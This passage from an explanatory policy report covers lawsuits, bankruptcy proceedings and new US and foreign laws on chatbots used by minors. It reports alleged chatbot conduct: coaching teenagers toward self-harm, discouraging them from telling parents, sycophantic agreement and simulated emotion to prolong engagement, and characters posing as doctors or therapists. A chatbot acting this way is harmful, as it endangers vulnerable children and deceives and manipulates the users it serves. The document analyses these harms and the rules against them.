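| Deception, brought by a state | The company made misleading claims to consumers | No |
| Unlawful collection of children's data | The company collected or used the data without the required consent | No |
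| Public nuisance | The company unreasonably interfered with public health or safety | No, but the state must show harm to the public |

Evidence is also easier for a state to obtain than for a family. A family needs a transcript and a convincing account of a teenager's last months. A state can compare OpenAI's public statements, such as its August 2025 admission that safeguards may degrade in long conversations, with the company's test results. Advice that ChatGPT gave to a tester posing as a child would also be relevant, even though nobody was hurt, because it shows what the product did.

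Courts usually treat vague statements, such as a company's assurance that it cares about safety, as opinion or advertising, so the states' deception claims need specific statements that were false or misleading when OpenAI made them. OpenAI could also point out that it publishes its failure rates in safety reports. The states would probably answer that few parents read those reports before a child downloads an app.

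*'OpenAI is hurting kids'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a public nuisance claim alongside the consumer claims. The nuisance claim is riskier because states have used the same theory against tobacco and opioid companies with mixed results. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that the state's nuisance law didn't cover making and selling lawful products. A judge who followed that reasoning could dismiss the nuisance claim against OpenAI and leave the deception claim in place.

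The states allege that ChatGPT coached some users, including teenagers, to hurt themselves or others. Arizona alleges that it encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. Adam Raine received similar messages. The states also cite the chatbot's sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to increase engagement. Intent to manipulate would be hard to prove, but the states may not need to prove it, because deception depends mainly on whether the company's claims were misleading.

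Bernard and Hendrix found that the states behind the eight suits share the same lawyers and that their complaints contain large identical passages, so the suits are weaker evidence than eight independent investigations would be. Filing separately does give the states several chances to persuade a judge, and it means that OpenAI could win in one state and lose in another on almost the same facts.

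OpenAI responded that no system is perfect and that ChatGPT has age-specific protections that many other AI products lack. ChatGPT does have such protections, and they may help the company oppose an order to change how it works now. They are a weaker defense against claims about what OpenAI told parents before introducing them. The comparison with other products doesn't rebut those claims either, because a product can be safer than its competitors and still be less safe than advertised.

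The states want civil penalties, damages, the deletion of data and court orders changing how ChatGPT works. States usually calculate penalties per violation, so the totals can be large. If a court counted 20,000 misled households in one state as separate violations and set the penalty at $5,000 each, OpenAI would owe $100 million. A family whose child had died might receive little or none of that money. Families still need their own suits, where proving causation remains the main obstacle.

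States can also act on what a character claims to be. Pennsylvania, Kentucky and other states later told the bankruptcy court that a sale of Character.AI must address chatbots posing as doctors. A state suing under its medical licensing laws may need to prove only that a character claimed to be a licensed doctor, not that anyone followed its advice.

### Claims about children's data

The states' secondary claim is that OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent and did too little to find out which users were children. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act requires many online services to get a parent's verified consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. A company breaks the law when it collects the data without that consent, so a state doesn't need to show what happened to the child afterwards.

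The federal law applies to services aimed at children and to companies that actually know a user is under 13. That knowledge is difficult to prove for a general-purpose chatbot. ChatGPT is open to adults, and a ten-year-old can enter a false birth year. A state might use messages about fourth-grade homework as evidence of the child's age, but it would have to show that OpenAI actually knew the child was under 13, not just that its software had processed the messages.

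The age limit also leaves out most of the young people in the lawsuits. None of the five who died by suicide would have been covered at the time of death, since the youngest was 13. B.R. would have been covered when she began using Character.AI at nine. State privacy laws can go further, and Montana is suing OpenAI under its own. A successful privacy claim could force a company to delete data or check ages more carefully, but it would not directly stop a chatbot from encouraging a 16-year-old to keep a secret from his parents.

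### What the social media cases add

The states are following a strategy they have already used against social media. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the October allegations resemble those Meta settled in August 2026. In both sets of cases, the states accuse a company of hiding its product's dangers, encouraging dependence, and collecting children's data without proper consent.

Judge Kuhl's ruling and a later jury verdict have shown that claims about addictive design can survive in court. Those outcomes and Meta's settlement make it harder for a chatbot company to call such claims hopeless, but a state suing OpenAI must still prove what OpenAI did.

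### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The federal government has mostly asked for information so far. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information about chatbots that act as companions. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without first accusing anyone of breaking the law.

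The FTC asked how the companies make money from user engagement, how they develop and approve characters, and how they test for harm before and after release. It also asked how they enforce age limits and what they do with personal information from conversations. The answers could fill one of the largest gaps in the public evidence, because the FTC can compel companies to explain what they measure even if they publish nothing.

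The orders added to the pressure on Character.AI before it restricted under-18s the following month. But studies of this kind can take years. The FTC sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its report in September 2024. On that schedule, a report on chatbots would appear in mid-2029. The FTC can open an enforcement case sooner if the answers suggest that a company has broken the law.

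### Why Character.AI went bankrupt

On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed in Delaware for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which allows a company to keep operating under court supervision while it reorganises or sells its assets. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and told users it would close the platform if it couldn't find a suitable buyer.

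Character.AI's finances suggest that lawsuits alone did not bankrupt the company. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company listed legal costs as one cause but acknowledged that the business was unsustainable even without them. *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives further figures from Koebler's article.

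| | Average or peak per month |
|---|---|
| Computing costs, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing costs, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing costs, January to August 2026 | About $7 million |
| Pay and benefits, January to August 2026 | About $2.5 million |
| Revenue from all sources, best month | $5.3 million |

Character.AI's revenue in its best month would not have covered its average computing costs in any of these periods, let alone salaries and legal fees. In August 2026, the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. The restrictions on under-18s may have reduced its income, but its costs were far above its revenue before it introduced them.

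The company had tried to raise money by adding advertisements in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Longer conversations bring in more advertising revenue, so a struggling company with less money to spend on users' safety may also have more incentive to hold their attention.

### The sale

Character.AI divided its assets into two parts. Disney offered $20 million for a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims the company holds. A separate buyer could bid for the app, the brand, the models and the users' accounts. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a firm created on 13 November 2026, became the opening bidder for this second part the next day.

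Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the firm's opening offer was $10 million and that Character.AI tried to keep its backers secret. The judge approved the firm as the opening bidder only on condition that the company name the backers, and Character.AI identified the New York investment firm Octave Advisors.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that Character.AI valued at more than $32 million in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on 2 December. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. The judge is due to consider the sales on 7 and 8 December 2026, and Character.AI expects to complete them around the end of the month.

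### What the bankruptcy means for families

A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses most lawsuits against the company. Governments can usually continue cases that enforce public safety or consumer protection laws, although they can't simply collect a money judgment. So Kentucky may be able to pursue its case while a family with a new claim has to wait. The pause normally protects only the bankrupt company, so a family could still sue Google.

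Character.AI wants to sell its assets "free and clear" of earlier claims, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). If the judge agrees, a family whose child was harmed in 2024 generally couldn't make the new owner pay. The family would instead seek a share of the sale money or of any insurance. The new owner would still be responsible for what it does after the sale, including how its chatbots interact with users.

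The bankruptcy sale may leave little money for creditors. The cash bids total $44.7 million, while Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* puts the company's debts at more than $50 million. If the company kept losing money at its August rate from the filing until the end of December, it would lose another $21 million to $24 million. The costs of running a business during bankruptcy are usually paid before older unsecured debts, which include most injury claims. This picture is rough because the company may have other cash, but a family with a new claim is unlikely to recover its full losses from the sale proceeds alone.

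The position of the families who settled in January depends on terms that are still secret. Families the companies had already paid can probably keep the money, since a bankruptcy court can normally reclaim ordinary payments only if the company made them in the 90 days before it filed. A family still waiting for Character.AI's share might have to claim it alongside the other creditors, but Google's share should be unaffected.

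### What happens to the stored chats

Character.AI's accounts contain highly sensitive records about children. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) reports more than 21 million American accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. The chats include conversations about suicidal thoughts and eating disorders, some of them with characters posing as therapists. Character.AI links the chats to users' profiles and internet addresses, and to risk scores for users it had flagged. The scores could also matter in court because they may show which users the company had identified as being in danger.

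Within two days of the bankruptcy filing, Oregon and a bipartisan coalition of states asked for protections for children and consumers (Nguyen, 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers*). In October, 39 states and the District of Columbia set nine conditions for any buyer of Character.ai and its data. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, found none of them in the standard contract that the company filed in November.

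On 23 November, 42 attorneys general formally objected to the sale. They argued that the buyer wouldn't have to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could pass the chats on to someone else. In that policy, Character.AI had told users that it did not sell personal information for money. Under American bankruptcy law, if a sale would break such a promise, the court generally has to appoint an independent privacy ombudsman and check whether the sale would violate other laws before approving it.

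Character.AI replied that it was selling a working platform, not data to a data buyer, and that existing users would keep their characters and chat histories. It also announced that it would not transfer under-18 users' accounts or associated data to the new owner. The attorneys general had asked the court to exclude children's chats, so they seem to have got much of what they wanted on this point, though the company has not credited them with the change.

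The exclusion could still miss many childhood conversations. A 13-year-old who claimed to be 20 may have an adult account. Someone who was 15 in April 2023, as J.F. was, is now an adult, so their childhood chats might transfer unless the terms go by the user's age at the time. Deleting teenagers' conversations would protect their privacy, but it could also destroy the families' best evidence of what the chatbot told their children.

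## What do American laws now require of chatbots used by minors?

American rules on chatbots and minors come almost entirely from the states. According to LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, twelve states had passed chatbot safety laws by July 2026, while Congress had passed none. The two most detailed laws, California's Adam's Law and a New York law from October 2026, will not take effect until 2027. Until then, the main statute protecting teenagers in California is a 2025 law that requires much less of companies.

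### SB 243, California's first law

California's *SB 243* became law on 13 October 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship across several conversations. It exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants. The definition depends on what a chatbot can do, so a company can't avoid it by calling its product an assistant. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect it to cover some general-purpose chatbots, if they can recall earlier conversations and meet a user's social needs when prompted. ChatGPT appears to fit this description when its memory is on.

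Some duties apply whatever the user's age. A company must disclose that its chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. It must publish a crisis protocol that includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must also warn that companion chatbots may not suit some minors.

SB 243 adds further duties for users the company knows are minors. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026), companies must tell these users that they are talking to AI, periodically remind them of this and that they should take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images. The reminders come every three hours. The knowledge requirement limits these duties considerably, because a company that never checks ages can treat a 13-year-old who gives a false birth year as an adult.

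The California law also gives injured people a private right of action, so they can sue without waiting for a public authority. They can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The minimum helps people whose injury is hard to put a dollar amount on, such as a teenager distressed to learn that a companion was a chatbot.

An earlier draft of California's bill would have restricted engagement optimisation more directly. According to a California Legislature analysis from mid-2025, the draft prohibited rewards at unpredictable intervals, the technique that makes slot machines hard to leave, and encouraging "increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Its three-hourly reminders applied to every user. Before the bill was signed in October, legislators dropped both prohibitions and limited the reminders to users known to be minors. The wording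 about engagement might have covered a system like Chai's, which chose replies by predicting whether the user would continue, but it might equally have covered a language tutor that reminds a pupil to practise.

### The alternatives that failed

On the day SB 243 became law, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064, which would have restricted minors' access to companion chatbots more tightly. According to Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025), Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's original bill would have banned "emotionally manipulative" chatbots for children, made developers classify their systems by potential harm, and required a parent's written consent before a company trained a model on a child's personal information. StateScoop reports that legislators narrowed the bill before it reached Newsom, but that he still thought it went too far.

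Common Sense Media and OpenAI later jointly backed a ballot initiative on children's AI safety but abandoned it. In 2026 Bauer-Kahan instead became a coauthor of SB 1119, a bill by Senator Steve Padilla, who had written SB 243. The bill would let minors use companion chatbots but restrict what the chatbots can do.

### Adam's Law and the age check

SB 1119, named after Adam Raine, passed its final Senate vote 39 to 0, and Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. Raine's parents called the law "a serious and much needed step forward" in a statement published by Senator Steve Padilla's office.

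*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026), which reproduces the bill's full text, keeps SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot but no longer lets a company rely on not knowing a user's age. An operator, meaning whoever makes the chatbot available in California, must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections for children. Applying the protections to everyone would be unpopular with adults, because they would face a two-hour daily limit that the company could lift only with actual knowledge that they were not children.

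Eichen and Leong explain how the age check should work. Another California law requires phones and computers to prompt for a user's age when someone sets up an account. An app then requests a signal that places the user in one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over. The law treats a company that receives the signal as knowing the user's age range. If there is no usable signal, for example when a teenager opens a chatbot in a web browser, the company must reasonably determine that the user is not a minor. The Attorney General's proposed rules permit facial age estimation, identity documents and cryptographic proofs of age, but not a user's own declaration.

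A company can also exclude minors. It must then check ages and publish a description of how it does so, but it is exempt from nearly all of the law's other requirements. The maker of a small companion app may prefer this to building parental controls.

### Risk assessments and crisis protocols

From 1 July 2027, a company that lets children use its chatbots must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified one. The assessment covers physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The company must describe how it tested for each harm and, if it used only public benchmarks, justify not doing other tests. It must then take reasonable measures against the risks it identified.

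Psychological harm counts only if it is severe and foreseeable in "a reasonable child". A company might argue that its chatbot would not have seriously harmed an ordinary 15-year-old, even if it harmed one who was already depressed. That reading would suit the documented cases poorly, because several of the young people were in distress before the worst exchanges.

The company's crisis protocol must include referring a child at risk to a hotline or similar service. If the company determines that there is a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, it must also take at least one of two steps. It can notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, unless doing so would risk serious harm to the child, or it can give the child a direct way to contact a crisis line. The company can therefore comply without telling the parents, even when their account is linked.

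A stronger duty applies after serious self-harm. If a company knows from the conversations that a child has seriously hurt themselves or died, it must notify a parent as soon as practicable and keep the relevant messages for at least three years. Adam Raine's parents allege that he told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts in two weeks. Under this rule, a company that knew of the first attempt would have had to try to notify his parents. A company could argue that it didn't know of an attempt if its software had flagged the message but no employee had read it, so much would depend on what a court accepts as knowledge.

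### Settings that only a parent can change

Adam's Law also sets limits that apply to every child by default:

- one hour in a single continuous session
- two hours a day across all companion chatbots under the operator's control
- no push notifications
- no persistent conversational memory

Parents can adjust each limit through a linked account. If no parent has linked an account, the limits stay in place. Parents must also be able to block access completely for a child under 16.

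The rule on memory is looser for 16- and 17-year-olds. They may reopen a saved conversation, provided the company doesn't use their stored chats to build a lasting profile. The company can turn memory on by default if it has controls that effectively stop memory from weakening its safeguards. For example, it might prevent the chatbot from returning to an earlier conversation about self-harm, or limit how long a conversation can run. At every age, the law lets a company retain information it needs to keep a child safe, so OpenAI could presumably keep using its short notes about earlier warning signs, called safety summaries.

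A two-hour cap would have cut Adam's alleged 3.7 hours a day by almost half, unless his parents had raised the limit. This comparison doesn't show whether shorter use would have protected him or whether teenagers would get around the limits.

The law could still allow a minor to use a chatbot for hours late at night. The boy in the earlier hypothetical, who talks to a chatbot from ten in the evening until two in the morning, would have to end his first session by eleven. But the law does not specify how long he must wait before starting another, and it does not define a day. If the company counted calendar days, he could use one day's two hours before midnight and the next day's two hours after it, with only brief pauses. A company could prevent this by counting use over any 24 hours, which the law permits but doesn't clearly require.

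### One day, three companies

The daily cap applies separately to each operator. If a 14-year-old girl uses companion chatbots from three unrelated companies and nobody has changed her settings, she has a separate daily cap with each company.

| Time | Chatbot | Her total with that company today |
|---|---|---|
| 4–5 pm | A | 1 hour |
| 5–6 pm | B | 1 hour |
| 6–7 pm | C | 1 hour |
| 7–8 pm | A | 2 hours |
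| 8–9 pm | B | 2 hours |
| 9–10 pm | C | 2 hours |

A minor can talk to chatbots from three companies for six hours without a break while all three companies comply, because the two-hour cap applies to each company separately. The cap covers everything a company controls, so a company can't avoid it by offering several characters or apps.

Switching takes some effort, since she must leave one conversation and resume another. But the ban on memory makes it easier, because under the default settings none of the companions would have more information about her than the others. Each company would also see only a third of her evening, so a gradual change in her mood would be harder to notice. A shared cap would solve this problem, but the companies would need to exchange records of when a particular child was online.

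### Behaviour the law bars

A company must take "reasonable measures" to prevent 14 kinds of behaviour towards children. Some concern dangerous content, such as encouraging self-harm or disordered eating. Others restrict ways of creating attachment or prolonging use. The chatbot must not:

- discourage a child from taking breaks, or suggest that the child needs to return frequently
- express or simulate romantic interest in the child
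- claim to be human, conscious or capable of emotion
- claim to understand the child through a special or unique relationship
- encourage the child to rely on it for emotional support
- use excessive praise or flattery that is out of proportion to the context
- ask for gifts or purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship
- discourage the child from telling a suitable adult about health or safety concerns
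- encourage the child to hide their use or get around parental controls

Several of these closely match replies in the lawsuits. ChatGPT told Adam it was wise to avoid opening up to his mother for now, which would probably count as discouraging him from telling a suitable adult. Hero told Juliana Peralta that the two of them had to work through her suicidal thoughts together, which looks like encouraging emotional reliance.

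The list covers subtler tactics less well. A company could argue that the "one more thing" message, the most effective in the experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, does not discourage users from taking a break. The ban on flattery doesn't clearly cover agreement. A chatbot can confirm a teenager's bleakest beliefs without praising him, and this form of sycophancy may be more dangerous than flattery.

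Adam's Law also doesn't stop a company from training a chatbot to raise retention or session length. The company could still use a reward model that gives higher scores to replies ending in a question, as long as it takes reasonable measures against the listed behaviours. This is the main difference from the early draft of SB 243, which addressed the aim of increasing engagement as well as particular methods.

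Separate rules limit what a company can earn from children's conversations. It can't sell personal information gathered through the chatbot or use what a child reveals in conversation to target advertising at them. It can still show age-appropriate advertisements based on the child's age, general location, device, or interest in a product during that session, so more use can bring in more advertising revenue, up to the daily cap.

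### Audits, penalties and family lawsuits

By 1 January 2029, an independent auditor must check whether a company has complied. If a chatbot comes out after that date, the audit must take place before its release. Audits then follow every two years, and before any major change that the company's own assessment shows would increase the risk to children. The company must publish a high-level summary and send a fuller one to the Attorney General, who can obtain the complete report for cause but must keep it confidential.

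Companies with gross revenue below $500 million in the previous year are exempt from audits until 2032. Character.AI took in $5.3 million in its best month, or about $64 million a year at that rate. The exemption saves small firms a substantial expense, but it also covers the kind of company behind most of the early lawsuits.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. If a company negligently left push notifications on for 10,000 children, the maximum penalty would be $50 million. Prosecutors can also enforce the rules on age checks, risk assessments and data.

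Adam's Law lets families sue over violations of its rules on the crisis protocol, default settings, notices and other safeguards, and barred behaviours, but only if the child suffered actual harm. Emotional harm must amount to serious emotional distress, and financial harm must exceed $1,000. Unlike SB 243, the law sets no minimum award. A family still has to prove that the violation caused the harm, but it may find a breach easier to establish, because it is simpler to show that a company left notifications on than that it failed to take reasonable care.

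Adam's Law leaves other legal duties in place, so families can also bring negligence and product liability claims. It does not mention arbitration clauses, which companies use to move disputes from court to private hearings.

### What legislators cut

Legislators rewrote much of the bill in its last round of amendments. The drafts published by CalMatters (2026) show what they removed.

| Subject | Earlier version in 2026 | Enacted law |
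|---|---|---|
| General duty | Ensure that the chatbot poses no unreasonable risk of a covered harm to a minor | None |
| Notice to a linked parent | Within 12 hours if the company knew, or should have known, of conversations about suicide or self-harm | As soon as practicable after an imminent threat, or a direct route to a crisis line instead |
| Known death or serious self-harm | Tell a parent, local authorities and the Attorney General within 12 hours | Tell a parent as soon as practicable |
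| Children's conversations | Keep all of them while the chatbot is in use and for 10 more years | Keep those indicating serious self-harm, or a risk of it, for at least three years |
| Custom instructions written by the child | Off by default | No rule |
| Expressing emotional attachment to a child | Barred | Not listed |
| First audit | By 1 July 2027 | By 1 January 2029 |
| Punitive damages for families | Expressly available | Not mentioned |

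Some of these cuts also protect children. Storing every child's conversations for a decade would have been a serious privacy risk, as the dispute over Character.AI's stored chats shows. Reporting every known act of serious self-harm to local authorities could have brought police to the home of a teenager who needed a doctor.

The loss of the general duty matters more. That duty would have covered tactics nobody had thought to list, and families could have used it to challenge a training goal such as higher retention. The enacted law keeps a narrower duty. Companies must reasonably mitigate the risks they identify, so its reach depends on how thoroughly they look for them. Families can't sue under it.

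Business groups had pressed for a narrower bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce found the compliance duties too prescriptive and burdensome. The American Innovators Network objected to the cost for startups. The Children's Advocacy Institute, however, argued that a companion bill with matching amendments did not go far enough. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have tried in several states to get some of their key products exempted from chatbot rules.

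### A six-month gap in California

Adam's Law appears to repeal SB 243's special protections for minors six months before it replaces them. Its first section deletes those protections and has no delayed start, so the deletion takes effect when the law does, on 1 January 2027, but the new safeguards, default settings and data rules don't start until 1 July. For the 181 days between those dates, neither California law will require a break reminder for minors, a disclosure to every known minor that the chatbot is AI, or specific measures against sexually explicit images.

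The general crisis protocol will remain, as will the duty to disclose that a chatbot is artificial when people would otherwise be misled. The age check also has no delayed start, so from January to June a company may have to find out which users are children before it has to give them any of the new protections.

The practical effect may be small. Companies have already built the SB 243 reminders and have little reason to remove them for half a year. Criminal laws on sexual material involving children also still apply. But a company that launches a new companion chatbot in the spring of 2027 could leave the reminders out. It could also skip the required risk assessment by releasing the product before July, and would not need one until it made a substantial change.

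TechNet, an industry group, had complained that SB 243 and the new bill overlapped, which may explain why legislators deleted the old provisions. Another bill amending the same section won't close the gap, because the Assembly moved it to the inactive file on 30 August, according to CalMatters' *SB 300* (2026). The legislature could still pass an urgent correction.

### New York's approach

New York's first law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, applies to users of all ages. It requires a crisis protocol and regular reminders that the companion is not human. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* notes that the law's definition is slightly narrower than California's because it refers to a chatbot's ability to retain a user's history and send unsolicited prompts.

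On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a much stricter law for minors, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). It applies to nearly any generative chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, so it clearly covers ChatGPT. Research, productivity and customer service tools are exempt only if they can't respond on other subjects. The Business Council of New York State had objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version would cover homework tools and coding assistants. The final text could still cover a homework tool that answers questions about friendship.

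A company must keep 12 "unsafe" features away from minors. They include suggesting that the chatbot is human or alive, implying a personal relationship with the user, making emotional appeals, and encouraging secrecy or isolation. The law bars both flattery and sycophancy, even when they are not excessive, so it addresses chatbots that agree with a child's worst thoughts more directly than California's law does. It also bars replies that optimise engagement at the expense of the chatbot's safety guardrails. Companies may still optimise engagement in other ways, and the law sets no time limit.

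Some of the prohibitions are so broad that they could prevent helpful replies. If a girl writes that nobody sat with her at lunch, a chatbot that asks how she feels might violate a ban on unsolicited questions about emotions. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that it was unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

New York's rule on memory could weaken a safeguard. A chatbot may not use personal or health information that a minor disclosed more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. Read literally, the rule would prevent a chatbot from using a boy's mention of suicide on Monday to respond more carefully on Wednesday. California's law makes an exception for safety information, but New York's does not. New York's Attorney General can write regulations, and it would be sensible for them to address this.

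Companies must offer more than one way to establish a user's age, including at least one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous. They may take a user's word only if the user says they are a minor. The Attorney General can seek up to $25,000 per violation. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that a court could also order a company to shut down a chatbot or destroy data. The law contains no private right of action, so a New York family would have to sue for negligence, product liability or another existing claim. It does void contract terms that waive liability under the law or make that liability harder to enforce.

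Both states regulate what chatbots write, so companies may challenge the laws under the First Amendment by arguing that chatbot output is protected speech. The Florida court left that question unresolved in *Garcia*.

### Other states

Most state laws are narrower than those of California and New York, and several are about disclosure to users of any age.

| Law | Chatbots covered | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
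| California, SB 243 (2025) | Companion chatbots, defined by what they can do | Crisis protocol for everyone; disclosure and three-hourly break reminders for known minors |
| California, Adam's Law (2026) | Same definition | Age checks, time limits, parental controls, 14 barred behaviours and audits |
| New York (2025) | AI companions that retain a user's history | Crisis protocol and reminders that the companion is not human |
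| New York (2026) | Nearly all generative chatbots | Age checks and 12 barred features for minors |
| Colorado (2026) | Any publicly available conversational AI service | Age estimation, among other duties |
| Utah (2025) | Mental health chatbots | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI; limits on advertising and on selling users' data |
| Maine (2025) | Chatbots that businesses use with consumers | Disclosure when a consumer might think the chatbot is human |

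Hawaii's Artificial Intelligence Disclosure and Safety Act was the latest state law in LaCasse's July count. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, Ambrose warns that nearly 100 state bills could create a patchwork of laws that complicates compliance without protecting children. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards to age verification and blanket bans.

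The complaint about complexity is partly justified. A company that wants to remember a 17-year-old's conversations could do so in California if it had the right controls, but could make very little use of those conversations in New York. It could still comply with both laws by following the stricter rule everywhere. Some state rules are also becoming more alike. Eichen and Leong note that Colorado's draft regulations would accept largely the same age estimation methods as California's.

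### Federal bills

The GUARD Act would go further than California or New York by banning AI companions for minors. It would also require all chatbots to disclose that they are not human and have no professional credentials. According to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (Senator Hawley's office, 2026), companies would face criminal penalties if their chatbots engaged in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicited them to commit self-harm or violence.

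The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026. The mothers of Adam Raine and Sewell Setzer attended the vote, according to Tech Oversight (2026), a group that supports the bill. The Senate placed the bill on its calendar on 11 May, and Bill Sponsor (2026) lists no later action or vote by the full Senate. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that civil liberties and privacy groups criticize the bill's language as too broad. As with AB 1064, the bill's effect depends largely on whether its definition of a companion also covers the assistants teenagers use for schoolwork.

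Senators Richard Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025, but Congress has not passed it. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let injured people sue in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Classifying AI systems as products would remove one of the main obstacles in the cases against OpenAI, which describes ChatGPT as a service.

Durbin retires in January 2027, when this Congress ends and any bill it hasn't passed lapses. Mollenkamp (2026) reports in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* that Durbin and Hawley are trying to use the remaining weeks for related measures. The Senate's annual defence bill includes their proposal to let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue online platforms. In November they introduced a bill to ban forced arbitration when a minor is harmed online. This bill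 could help families who sue chatbot companies, because a right to sue under a law such as Adam's Law is less useful if a contract sends the case to a private hearing.

Other proposals overlap with these. Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced the SAFE KIDS Act in June 2026, which Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes as a comprehensive federal framework for chatbots and child safety. In August a Senate committee advanced four bills on addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that this set up a conflict with the House, which had already passed a package that several senators called "toothless".

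### Whether federal law will override the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, and Congress can also reserve a whole subject for itself. This is called pre-emption. A federal chatbot law could set a minimum that states may exceed, or it could replace state rules entirely. The GUARD Act takes the first approach and would allow states to enact their own protections, according to Tech Oversight's summary.

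By contrast, a broader Senate draft from September 2026 would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Families might gain the kind of general duty that California's legislators removed, but could lose the time limits, parental controls and specific prohibitions that are easier to enforce. The net effect on families would depend on whether the federal duty covered emotional harm to individual children and whether families could sue under it.

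Levy reports that President Donald Trump has warned states against regulating AI. His December 2025 executive order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but it excluded child safety protections from the state laws he wanted Congress to override. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so state chatbot laws stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. California's time limits might never take effect if Congress adopted the September draft's override before July 2027 without an exception for children.

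## How do other countries protect minors from chatbot harm?

Outside the United States, most rules that apply to chatbots come from laws on other subjects, such as pornography, social media posts or personal data. Australia mainly regulates the material a chatbot may show children. Britain's law covers only chatbots that work in certain ways, which leaves out many companion chatbots. China has written rules specifically for chatbots that simulate a relationship, and the European Union has proposed some.

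### Australia: control the content or check the age

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, enforces the Age-Restricted Material Codes. Industry drafted the codes, which became legally enforceable once the Commissioner registered them. According to eSafety's *From homework to heartache*, they began to apply on 9 March 2026 and cover pornography, violence, self-harm, disordered eating and suicidal ideation. A few age-check requirements started on 27 June, according to a fact sheet from eSafety (2026).

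Under the codes, a companion chatbot company must either stop its chatbot from generating the restricted material or use age assurance to keep children away from it. The company must also provide crisis and mental health information. eSafety's *Online safety codes introduce real-world protections for children online* states that age checks must be "accurate, robust, fair and reliable", so asking users to type in their birth year isn't enough.

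A company that blocks the restricted material for everyone can avoid checking ages. Its chatbot could still tell a 13-year-old every night that nobody understands her as well as it does, because affection isn't restricted. The duty to provide crisis information is more relevant to the documented deaths. Juliana Peralta used Character.AI almost a year before it had a crisis pop-up, and a rule like Australia's would have required the company to offer help from the start.

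A company that breaches a direction to comply faces penalties of up to A$49.5 million. In October 2025, the Commissioner also used a separate power to demand that four companion chatbot companies explain how they protected children, with penalties of up to A$825,000 a day for failing to answer. One was Character.AI's developer, whose app reportedly had nearly 160,000 monthly users in Australia, according to eSafety. Digital Policy Alert records that the developer replied that it had made or planned changes including age assurance, restrictions on open-ended chat and software that analyses the sentiment of conversations.

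eSafety reports that some of the four companies have since improved their age checks. The notices may have helped, but Character.AI was also under pressure in the United States at the time.

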